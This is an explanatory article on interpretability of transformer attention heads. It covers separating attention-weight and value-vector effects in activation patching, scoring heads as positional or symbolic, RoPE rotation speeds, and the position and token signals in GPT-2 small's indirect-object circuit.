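Patching a head's whole output changes both its attention weights and its value vectors. To separate them, a researcher computes the head's output twice more, once with the attention weights from the moved text and the original value vectors, and once with the original attention weights and the value vectors from the moved text.

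Say that moving "Bob" lowers its attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2. Its value vector also changes, because "Bob" has absorbed different context in its new place, and the vector's push on the logit difference falls from 2 to 1.5. Multiplying weight by push gives the contribution in each case:

| | Original value vector (2) | Moved value vector (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight (0.6) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
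| Moved weight (0.2) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The contribution falls from 1.2 to 0.3, a change of −0.9. Changing only the weight gives −0.8, and changing only the value vector gives −0.3. These add up to −1.1, and the remaining +0.2 is their interaction, because a weaker value vector lowers the contribution less when the head hardly attends to it. Changing the two in sequence hides the interaction and makes the answer depend on the order. The weight accounts for −0.8 and the value vector for −0.1 if the weight changes first, but −0.6 and −0.3 if the value vector changes first. Reporting the total change, the two separate effects and the interaction avoids this problem.

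When several tokens move, the researcher also has to decide which weight to combine with which value vector. She can pair them by place, so that the new weight at the first place multiplies the old vector at the first place, or by token, so that A's new weight multiplies A's old vector. The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that A's value vector contributes 2 and B's contributes 0, wherever they stand. One head puts all its weight on the first place and another puts all its weight on A, so in the order A, B both heads output 2. After the swap:

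| Head attends to | Pairing | New weights, old vectors | Old weights, new vectors | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | by place | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First place | by token | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Token A | by place | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Token A | by token | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the head that attends to the first place, the whole change in output comes from the value vectors if we pair by place and from the weights if we pair by token. Both descriptions are correct, but pairing by place is more natural for testing position because a head that depends only on position then shows no effect through the weights. With this pairing, oddly, changing only the weights or only the value vectors completely removes the output of the head that attends to A, while the full swap leaves it unchanged.

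### What published experiments have found

Some methods act on only one of the two routes. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reduced attention to a token by adding $\ln \eta$ to its score, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. This multiplies the token's weight by $\eta$ and then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, weights of 0.73 and 0.27 become 0.58 and 0.42. The other token therefore contributes more, which doesn't happen when a value vector is zeroed. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also treated the routes separately. In one test it removed the attention to a heavily attended token, and in another it kept the weights but gave that token an ordinary token's value vector. Zheng and colleagues point out that removing a token's contribution tests whether the model needs it, while replacing its value vector tests whether wrong information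 there does harm.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, ran the full comparison of weights and value vectors. Their prompts contained instructions, such as a rule to cook vegan food, and a retrieved text that either fitted the instructions or conflicted with them. They copied attention outputs from the fitting run into the conflicting run, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards valid answers, in units of log-probability. The last column is what remains after subtracting the two partial effects from the full one:

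| Model | Both replaced | Value vectors only | Weights only | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 0.934 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 1.472 | 0.265 | 0.438 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 0.857 | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 1.400 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Value vectors alone recovered 65 to 83% of the full effect, and attention weights alone recovered 9 to 15%. The remainder includes the interaction between them and any uneven response in later layers. It can also be negative, as when Jiang and colleagues edited only the retrieved text in Qwen3-14B and the two partial effects added up to 111% of the full one.

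Other experiments also found larger effects from value vectors. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) exchanged either the images' attention weights or their value vectors in medical models that read both images and text. Exchanging value vectors changed the answers more, even with 25% or 50% noise added to the weights. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied sentences in which a war begins in one year and the model has to complete a later year. Patching the queries and keys of the relevant heads from prompts whose starting year ended in 01 lowered performance by 15%, while patching their value vectors the same way disrupted it entirely.

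This doesn't show that position is unimportant. The greater-than experiment changed the digits of a year but not its position, so even a head that attends purely by position could show a large effect through its value vectors. The kind of prompt change largely determines which route can show an effect.

The order of the tokens can matter too. Li and colleagues changed the number of Bs from 50 to 150, patched the value vectors and the weights separately, and scored each patch by how closely it reproduced the effect of the new count, with 1 being a perfect match. In three of their four orderings, value vectors scored 0.85 to 0.92 and weights scored 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth, where all the Cs came before the Bs, weights scored 0.72 and value vectors 0.61. They selected heads separately for each ordering, so the difference may come from the heads as much as from the order.

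One also cannot assume that weights carry position and value vectors carry identity. This is close to true in the model used by *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), which supplies position vectors to the queries and keys but not to the value vectors. In its first layer, position can affect a head's output only through the weights. The heads that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla are similar. They attend to the letter of the correct answer, A to D, and copy it. Their queries and keys partly represent an order slot, such as "third item in the list", and their value vectors represent which letter it is. This account only partly explained the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced A to D.

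In other heads the value vectors carry position. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, a strip of panels that each held a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a given shape. The donor run had a different image and asked about a different shape. They chose each pair of runs so that every kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different letter, which makes the answer itself a test of competing explanations. The main results on 500 pairs were:

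| What they replaced | Resulting answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The letter in the donor's requested shape, found in the original image | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | The letter in the original image, at the panel where the donor's image has the originally requested shape | 83.1% |
| Both | The letter in the original image, at the donor's chosen panel | 95.0% |
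| Image value vectors read by the 16 heads that locate the panel | Unchanged | 95.4% |
| Value vectors read by 16 later heads | The letter in the original image, at the donor's chosen panel | 87.5% |

Gandikota and colleagues argue that the answers stay the same because the value vectors at that stage carry a panel's location, which is the same in both images. The model reads the letter only later. The 16 later heads pass the chosen location to the token where the answer begins, so replacing their value vectors makes the model read a different panel. The answers rule out the possibility that these heads carry the letter, because a copied letter would have come from the donor's image. Knowing only that the effect ran through value vectors would not have ruled this out.

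## How are a model's heads scored as positional or symbolic?

Testing a single head with swaps, replacements and patches takes many runs, and Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads. Urrutia and colleagues score all of them with one procedure. They first define positional and symbolic behaviour exactly, then loosen the definitions so that real heads can meet them to a degree.

### The two definitions

Keep the attending token fixed at the last position, and let $S(k,j)$ be the attention score that the vector from position $k$ would receive at position $j$. In the original order every vector is in its own place, so the scores are $S(1,1)$, $S(2,2)$ and so on. Let $\pi$ be any rearrangement of the earlier positions. A head is positional on this input if, for every rearrangement and every earlier position $j$,

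$$S(\pi(j),\,j) = S(j,\,j)$$

and symbolic if

$$S(j,\,\pi(j)) = S(j,\,j)$$

So a place keeps its score in the positional case, and a vector keeps its score in the symbolic case.

Both definitions apply to one input at a time, so the same head can be positional on one text and symbolic on another. In an extreme example from Urrutia and colleagues, all the earlier tokens have the same key vector. Every RoPE head is then positional, because the keys differ only in position. Very repetitive text is therefore a poor choice for this test.

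### Why a focused head can't be both

Suppose that a head nearly satisfies both equations, and compare the scores at two positions, $j$ and $k$. We can get from one to the other in two steps:

$$S(j,j)-S(k,k) = \underbrace{[S(j,j)-S(k,j)]}_{\text{new vector, same place}} + \underbrace{[S(k,j)-S(k,k)]}_{\text{same vector, new place}}$$

The first bracket is close to zero if the head is nearly positional, and the second is close to zero if it is nearly symbolic. If both are close to zero, the two original scores are almost equal. The same holds for every pair of earlier positions, so the head spreads its attention evenly over them.

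The exclusion theorem puts a number on this. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average of $[S(\pi(j),j)-S(j,j)]^2$ over all rearrangements and all earlier positions, and let $D_{\text{sym}}$ be the same average for $[S(j,\pi(j))-S(j,j)]^2$. Then the variance of the original scores satisfies

$$\text{Var} \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$$

The proof uses the two steps above. The variance is half the average squared difference between two scores picked at random, and $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$.

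In the two-token example from the previous section, $D_{\text{pos}}$ is 2 and $D_{\text{sym}}$ is 0.5, so the variance can't exceed 2.5. The actual variance is 0.25 in the order A, B and 2.25 in the order B, A, so the bound can be very loose or nearly exact for the same head.

The theorem leaves out the attending token's own position. A head that gives 90% of its weight to the attending token and spreads the rest evenly counts as both positional and symbolic, although it is highly focused.

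### From definitions to measured scores

Real heads rarely satisfy either equation exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close they come. They work with attention weights instead of attention scores, averaged over each block of text, and swap two blocks at a time. Let $v$ hold the averages at the two locations before the swap, $\tilde v$ the same two numbers in reverse order, and $v'$ the averages at the two locations afterward. The positional and symbolic scores are

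$$s_{\text{pos}} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha \cos(v', v) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha \cos(v', \tilde v)$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The factors $\alpha$ sum to 1 and are larger for swaps between blocks with very different weights.

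The first row below applies the formulas to the two-token example, using unrounded weights. The other rows are invented cases that show how the scores behave:

| Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
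| 0.60, 0.20 | 0.06, 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Position affects the first head's log-odds half as much as content does, but the head still gets a symbolic score of 0.95 because A keeps the larger weight in both orders.

The symbolic score also depends on how focused a head is. If the weights stay in place when the tokens move, the score is 0.10 for weights of 0.95 and 0.05, but 0.92 for weights of 0.60 and 0.40. One has to read the two scores together, preferably alongside the weights.

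In the last row, the positional score is a perfect 1 even though the head has moved nine tenths of this attention elsewhere, because cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths.

A head also cannot score low on both. Because attention weights are never negative, the squares of the two similarities add up to at least 1 for every swap, so the two averaged scores also add up to at least 1. A head that responds to a swap by splitting its attention evenly fits neither definition, yet it gets 0.74 on both scores.

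### Exchanged vectors or a rewritten prompt?

A researcher could make the swap by exchanging the vectors that enter one head, or by rewriting the prompt and running the whole model again. The formulas in Urrutia and colleagues' appendix describe the first method, since the formulas rearrange the sequence of vectors entering the head. But they describe their experiment as generating alternative inputs by swapping blocks, which sounds like the second. They never explicitly say they reran the model, though that is the more natural reading of how they got their results.

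The choice of whether to rerun the model after reordering the text makes no difference in the first layer of a RoPE model, because the vectors there depend only on the tokens. It matters in deeper layers, because a rerun changes which other text influences each sentence's vectors. This change accounted for most of the effect of reordering that Huang and colleagues measured in those layers.

A rerun can also change the query, which the definitions hold fixed. Suppose an early head finds Alice's sentence by her name and passes its location to the last token, and a later head uses this location to attend to the sentence. When Alice's sentence moves, the early head passes on the new location and the later head's attention follows, so a rerun gives the later head a high symbolic score. If the researcher had instead exchanged the vectors inside the later head and kept its query, its attention would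 have stayed at the old location, and it would have looked positional.

If the model was rerun, a symbolic score reflects what attention does in the model as a whole more than how an individual head computes its attention scores.

### The heads of Gemma and four other models

Urrutia and colleagues ran their main experiment, with the list of 256 people and their favourite colours, on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Each text ended with a question about one person. A model could find the answer by the person's name or by the pair's place in the list, and a later section covers how models choose between the two. The researchers asked about nine evenly spaced pairs in turn and made nine rearrangements for each question.

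Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers tended to be more symbolic. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated. Much of this correlation comes from the arithmetic of the scores, although Urrutia and colleagues take it as strong support for the exclusion theorem. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one of the two blocks before a swap, the squares of its two similarities add up to almost exactly 1, so one can only be high if the other is low.

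The heads' behaviour also depended on the position of the queried pair. Most heads behaved symbolically when the question was about the first pair, but the balance gradually shifted towards positional behaviour as the question moved towards the 256th pair. A head's label therefore applies to a particular question, and testing only early pairs would make the model look more symbolic than testing only late ones.

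Urrutia and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and two Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. Symbolic behaviour predominated in all four when the question concerned the first pair. However, all of these results come from a single task, and its text is unusually regular.

Neither score measures a head's effect on the output, because the formulas don't include the value vectors or the output matrix. The scores can help a researcher choose which heads to patch, but patching is still needed to measure that effect.

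### Rotation speeds

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proposed that fast and slow rotations in RoPE serve different purposes. In Gemma 7B they found heads with clear positional patterns, such as one that attends to the previous token, and linked these patterns to the fast rotations (high frequencies). They also found a broadly semantic head whose queries were largest in the slow pairs of coordinates. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no clear pattern of this kind, so the rotation probably causes the pattern in the queries and keys.

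One head is hard to classify as positional or symbolic. In this head, tokens after an apostrophe attend to the apostrophe, which seems to require both that the attended token be an apostrophe and that it be nearby.

Urrutia and colleagues extended the idea to every head in Gemma 2 2B. The attention score under RoPE is a sum with one term for each pair of coordinates, so they treated each pair as a tiny head with a single rotation speed and computed its two scores. Each head in this model has 128 such pairs. Three patterns emerged:

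| Rotation speed | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Slow | Symbolic |
| Moderately fast | Positional |
| Fastest | High on both scores in some heads, with near-uniform attention |

At the slow end, a pair that turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian per place turns by only 0.15 radians over 1,500 places, and the cosine of that angle is 0.99. Moving a token across the whole text therefore hardly changes how well its key matches the query.

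High scores on both measures may mean little for the fastest coordinate pairs. If the query and key have very small values in a pair, that pair gives almost the same score to every position, so it counts as both positional and symbolic whatever its speed, but it hardly influences the head. Urrutia and colleagues checked the size of the keys in one layer 12 head that scored high on both measures overall. Most of the keys' magnitude was in the slowest pairs, which explains the head's symbolic score, and some was spread over pairs of intermediate speed, which explains its positional score.

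### Models with a restricted speed

These profiles show correlations. To test whether the rotation speed determines what a head can do, Urrutia and colleagues trained small models from scratch with one layer, one head and one speed that they chose. Each text had 32 tokens followed by a query.

In the index task, the query is a number and the answer is the token at that position. A symbolic head can't solve it, because reordering the tokens before the query only reorders the terms of the sum that the head outputs, so its answer stays the same when the right answer changes. In the retrieval task, the text is a list of symbols paired with numbers, the query is one of the symbols, and the answer is the number paired with it. A simple positional head can't solve this task, because it still attends to the old place after the pair has moved. Urrutia and colleagues also construct a rather artificial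 positional head that can solve it, because its later processing makes up for the misplaced attention.

The trained models failed the index task when the rotation was too slow and the retrieval task when it was too fast. The first failure follows from the solution they learned, in which all the keys point in one direction and the query is turned to line up with them only at the requested position. With rotation speed $\theta$, the score at position $i$ for a requested position $j$ is $\cos(\theta(j-i))$. At a speed of $\pi/33$, the right position scores 0.0045 higher than its neighbour. At a tenth of that speed, the margin is a hundred times smaller, and the head barely distinguishes the two. If the speed is too high, the cosine returns to its maximum at a wrong position.

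When the rotation speed didn't suit the task, accuracy depended on where the answer was in the text. Accuracy was worst in the middle when rotation was too slow for the index task, and near the ends when rotation was too fast for the retrieval task.

A third task needed both abilities. The query symbol could occur several times, and the model had to return the pair from its last occurrence. Models with one rotation speed failed. A head with two speeds succeeded when one speed was zero, which let it match the symbol, and the other was slow enough for it to prefer the later occurrence.

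These experiments intervene on the speed, so they support a causal claim that the profiles of Gemma's heads can't support. But that claim is limited to what a one-layer model can learn under a restriction imposed before training. Showing that a trained head in Gemma relies on its fast pairs would require editing those pairs in Gemma.

### Counting back and matching letters

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked the scores during training. They trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer on a number task, and a second model of the same design on a letter task. Both tasks require one to four jumps through a sequence of 17 tokens.

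In the number task, each number is how many places to go back. For the shortened sequence "p q r s 3 1 2", the model starts at the final 2, goes back two places to the 3, then goes back three places and answers "q". In the letter task, when a pair has two letters, the second matches the first letter of an earlier pair. For "a4 b7 c1 db ed", the model goes from "ed" to "db" and then to "b7", which is the answer.

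Both scores started high in every layer, because an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly. Accuracy reached its maximum only after the heads became "pure", with one score high and the other low. In the number task, positional heads appeared one after another, and the model learned to make one jump, then two, three and four. The letter task needed only symbolic heads. The last of them appeared in the final layer, and the model learned to make one, two, three and four jumps at nearly the same time.

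The rotation speeds fit the earlier findings. In the number task, the first four layers had average speeds of 0.87 to 1 radian per place. Layers 5 to 11 (counting from 0) averaged about 0.005 and mostly carried the answer forward by symbolic attention. In the letter task, every layer after the first had a speed of about 0.01 or less.

Urrutia and colleagues prefer these scores to patching because they take little compute, apply to any task and cover several attending positions at once. However, the scores don't show whether a head passes the answer on. In their number task, the last token already attended to the place it pointed to in layers 1 and 2, but no information moved because the letter hadn't yet arrived there. The head in layer 3 attended to the same place and copied the answer. Attention patterns of this kind can look equally positional in all three layers. The link between pure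 heads and accuracy is also based on timing, in one trained model per task.

### Longer inputs

The follow-up predicts that positional mechanisms work less well on long inputs, because the margin between the highest attention score and the next highest shrinks. A head with one rotation speed gives each position an angle on a circle, and as the text gets longer, some wrong position ends up with nearly the same angle as the right one. In the construction that Urrutia and colleagues analyse, the margin for the number task is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ at length $n$, which is 0.002 for 100 tokens. For the letter task, with eight letters and the speed of one of the trained model's early layers, the corresponding limit is 0.13. These limits apply to heads with a single speed, but a real head can combine many.

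The trained models behaved as predicted. Urrutia and colleagues added irrelevant tokens to the start of the sequence without changing the path to the answer. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, fifty times its training length. The number model could barely handle longer inputs.

They then gave one-jump versions of both tasks to three large language models, with written-out reasoning turned off. Each cell below shows accuracy on the number task and then on the letter task, averaged over five sets of sequences:

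| Length | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.80 |

The choice of models somewhat favours the letter task. Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that reached 85% on that task at length 16, which ruled out three others, but set no minimum for the number task. This may explain part of the gap between the tasks at short lengths, but not why accuracy on the number task falls so fast.

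The cause of that fall is less certain in the large models than in the small ones. The experiment measured only the large models' answers, so it doesn't show which heads they used or whether those heads were positional. Their tokens also may not correspond one-to-one with the items in the list, so going back 50 items may mean going back a different number of positions. A model that can't count the items would fail the number task even if its positional heads worked.

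## What happened when names were moved in GPT-2's indirect-object task?

Wang and colleagues measured how attention heads affect the output of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, which positional and symbolic scores don't measure. They gave some of the heads information from sentences with rearranged names. This is probably the best-known attempt to separate a token's position from its identity.

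The task is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of them.

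The sentences included both orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", so swapping the two names rarely changes which name the model prefers. The heads that steer the choice turned out to rely mostly on the names' positions rather than on the names themselves, but a researcher who looked only at the answers might conclude the opposite.

### Heads that copy and heads that steer

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching, using donor sentences that contained three unrelated names. They found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 directly raise the logit of the right name, and called them name mover heads. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.) From the last token, the name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. They also copy names in general. When the researchers passed a name's vector through a name mover's value and output matrices, that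 name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, affect the name movers' queries. Patching all four increased the name movers' attention to the first "John", so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads (S for subject).

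| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Detect the repetition and pass on where the first "John" is |
| Induction heads | second "John" | the word after the first "John" | The same, by a different route |
| S-inhibition heads | last token | second "John" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | last token | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |

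The whole circuit has 26 heads, including some backup heads that matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51, but their output contains information about the position of the first. Earlier heads have put that information at the second "John", and it has to reach the S-inhibition heads through the value vectors there, so an attention map of these heads would not show it.

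### Six sets of donor sentences

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. Their output could contain a position signal, which reduces attention to the place of the first "John" whatever name is there, or a token signal, which reduces attention to the name "John" wherever it is. Both signals favour "Mary" in the original sentence, so Wang and colleagues needed donor sentences in which the signals conflict.

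Three edits produced the donor sentences: replacing both names with random ones, swapping the first two names, and exchanging the roles so that Mary gives the drink to John. Exchanging the roles inverts both signals, because the repeated name is now "Mary", which also comes first. Swapping the first two names as well puts "Mary" second, which restores the original position signal. In the table below, "Anna" and "Mark" stand for the random names. The logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in the original sentence, after patching all four S-inhibition heads from the donor.

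| Edit | Names in the donor sentence | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary and John …, John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| Random names | Anna and Mark …, Mark gave | original | random | 2.45 |
| Swap and role exchange | John and Mary …, Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| Swap | John and Mary …, John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 |
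| Random names and swap | Mark and Anna …, Mark gave | inverted | random | −1.96 |
| Role exchange | Mary and John …, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because their position and token signals conflict. The model still prefers "Mary" when only the token signal is inverted, but it prefers "John" when only the position signal is inverted. Position outweighs token identity in both cases.

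Patching from a donor sentence with random names, such as Anna and Mark, preserves 69% of the original logit difference, even though that sentence contains nothing about Mary or John. When both signals are inverted, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, even though the input text is unchanged.

### Deriving the fit by hand

Wang and colleagues summarized the six results as $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$. Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. Across the six conditions, the products $p \times t$ sum to zero, so least squares gives each coefficient separately. Writing $L$ for the logit difference:

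$$\frac{\sum pL}{\sum p^2} = \frac{3.55+2.45+1.77+0.99+1.96+3.16}{6} = \frac{13.88}{6} \approx 2.31$$

$$\frac{\sum tL}{\sum t^2} = \frac{3.55-1.77-0.99+3.16}{4} = \frac{3.95}{4} \approx 0.99$$

Inverting the position signal changes $p$ by 2 and lowers the logit difference by about 4.6, while inverting the token signal changes $t$ by 2 and lowers it by about 2.0. The position signal has about 2.3 times the effect of the token signal.

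The formula assumes that the two effects simply add up. This is nearly true: inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 with the original token signal, 4.41 with a random one and 4.93 with an inverted one. But the formula also misses in the same direction every time:

| Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Formula | Residual | Residual after subtracting 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
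| original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

All six residuals are positive, and they average 0.28, so the formula lacks a constant. Adding one leaves both coefficients the same, because $p$ and $t$ each average zero over the six conditions. It reduces the average error from 0.28 to 0.10, or from about 8% of the original logit difference to 3%. (Wang and colleagues report 7% for their version.)

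The constant is a preference for "Mary" that remains whichever donor the researchers use. It could plausibly come from the rest of the model. The patch replaces the output of only four heads. The others still process a sentence in which "John" is the repeated name, and some of them may increase the preference for "Mary" without going through those four. Inverting a signal may also fail to produce an equal and opposite change in the output, because attention weights are limited to between 0 and 1. The six averages, which Wang and colleagues report without confidence intervals, aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

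### Which kind of position?

The swap moves the first "John" from absolute position 4 to 2, increases its distance from the second "John" from 6 to 8, and moves it from second to first in the order of names. The position signal could therefore depend on any of the three.

Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer prefixes. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after. The prefix moved both occurrences of "John" by the same amount, so this is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend on absolute position. They expected the signal to consist mostly of the relative distance between the two occurrences. However, the prefix changed neither that distance nor the order slot, so the test can't distinguish between them. Adding filler between the two occurrences would have changed the distance but kept the slot the same.

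Later experiments suggest that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that scaling a single component of head 8.10 was enough to switch the name movers' attention to the other name. Scaling the component down inhibited the repeated name more when that name came first and less when the other name came first. A signal that identified "John" shouldn't depend on order in this way, so *Talking Heads* describes the signal as a choice between inhibiting "name one" and "name two". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also describes the main signal as one about the first or second name.

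In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break an activation down into a few active features, often easier to interpret than the activation. They concluded that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and", not on its absolute position or relative distance. In their test, 93% of the logit difference remained after three simultaneous changes to the prompts.

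This makes the word "position" ambiguous. In a pair such as "Mary and John", the second name is also the name after "and", so a model could identify it either by counting names or by detecting a particular neighbouring word. The induction heads suggest how it might detect the neighbouring word, because they attend to the word after the first occurrence of the repeated name, which is "and" if that name comes first and "went" if it comes second. The apparent position signal in the S-inhibition heads may therefore come partly from the identity of a neighbouring token. A list of three names, such as "Anna, Mary and John", would help separate the two accounts because it has two names before "and".

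### Where the position signal comes from

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the duplicate token heads and induction heads produce the position signal. When they patched these earlier heads from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. The fall was less than 8% as large when they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same place.

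These earlier heads account for most of the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the token signal more directly, because they attend to the second "John" and can copy the name from there.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the earlier heads overlap heavily with those used in a task about the colours of objects, so they aren't specific to the indirect-object task. Later heads can use what these heads detect in different ways. In the colour task, a repeated object directs attention towards the answer, whereas in the indirect-object task a repeated name directs attention away from that name.

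### What remained unexplained

Wang and colleagues say they don't fully know what the position and token signals are, and call the question one of the most interesting directions for further work. They didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the output of induction heads, which are better known for continuing repeated text, comes to serve as a position signal. They also didn't have time to check whether the duplicate token heads copy information from the model's position vectors.

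The account also leaves out the MLP layers, the model's other main components, which process each token's vector separately. Removing every MLP layer except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads can't do the task alone.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, the added sentence says that Mary had a good day, and then John gives someone the milk. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model preferred the wrong name in 0.4% of cases, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The six-condition formula doesn't cover this case because it is based on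 sentences that repeat exactly one name.

### Turning the signals into variables

Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads together, so their results don't show which part of the heads' output carries each signal. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, made this into a test. They wrote a small causal model, in effect a short program, with one variable for the position of the repeated name and another for its identity. The program compares each variable with the actual sentence, sets $p$ and $t$ to 1 for a match or −1 for a mismatch, and predicts the logit difference:

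$$L = 0.048 + 2.005\,p + 0.768\,t$$

Mueller and colleagues fitted this formula to new data from GPT-2 small, using 43 templates and 166 names instead of the original 15 and 100. The position signal again had the larger effect, 2.6 times that of the token signal, but the constant was close to zero. Their omission of the random-name conditions doesn't explain the difference, because the four corresponding results from Wang and colleagues average 0.29. The constant probably depends on the choice of sentences, so it is a poor basis for claims about the rest of the circuit.

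The appendix of *MIB* says that exchanging the roles inverts only the token signal, but in its example sentences the exchange inverts both the token and position signals. The fit probably used the right labels, because applying the wrong ones to the original four results gives a position coefficient of −0.10, which is far from 2.

With the formula in place, a method has to find the part of the heads' output that corresponds to one variable. Replacing only that part with its value from a donor run should change the logit difference as the program predicts. For example, inverting only position should take it from 2.82 to −1.19. The errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

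| Method | What it replaces | Position error | Token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | The full output of chosen heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Mask over principal components | Selected directions in which the outputs vary most | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Mask over dimensions | Selected coordinates of the outputs | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Distributed alignment search | Directions learned with the causal model as a guide | 2.20 | 2.08 |

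Distributed alignment search did best on both variables, though only narrowly on position. An error of 2.20 still means a typical prediction is off by about 1.5. Part of that error must come from ordinary variation between sentences, because the program predicts only four different values.

A low error in the position column is stronger evidence than a low error in the token column, because a patch that has little effect can still get a fairly low token error. In cases where the token should have been inverted, a patch that did nothing would miss the predicted change by only 1.54 on average, or 2.4 when squared. Where position should have been inverted, it would miss by 4.01, or 16.1 when squared.

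The results for whole heads fit this concern. Replacing a single head to change the position gave errors between 5.81 and 12.03, while replacing the best group of three gave an error of 2.45. Single heads worked best for changing the token, and one group of three had an error of 10.20. This is probably because the heads carry both signals, so replacing several of them to change the token also changes the position. Learned directions reduce this problem because they can pick out one signal within a head.

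Mueller and colleagues assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the token to head 8.10. These assignments don't establish a clean split between the heads. Using 8.10 instead of 7.9 in the position group raised the error only from 2.45 to 2.52, and *Talking Heads* found its first-or-second-name signal in 8.10. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) also describes the S-inhibition heads as passing on both position and token information.

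### Reruns and newer models

Munigety (2026) repeated part of the work on GPT-2 small in *From Correlation to Cause*. The average logit difference was 3.73, and the three heads with the largest positive effects were the same name movers, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0. Patching head 9.9 had almost the same effect after the prompts were reworded. This supports the account of the copying heads but doesn't test the position signal, because the paired sentences had different names in the same order.

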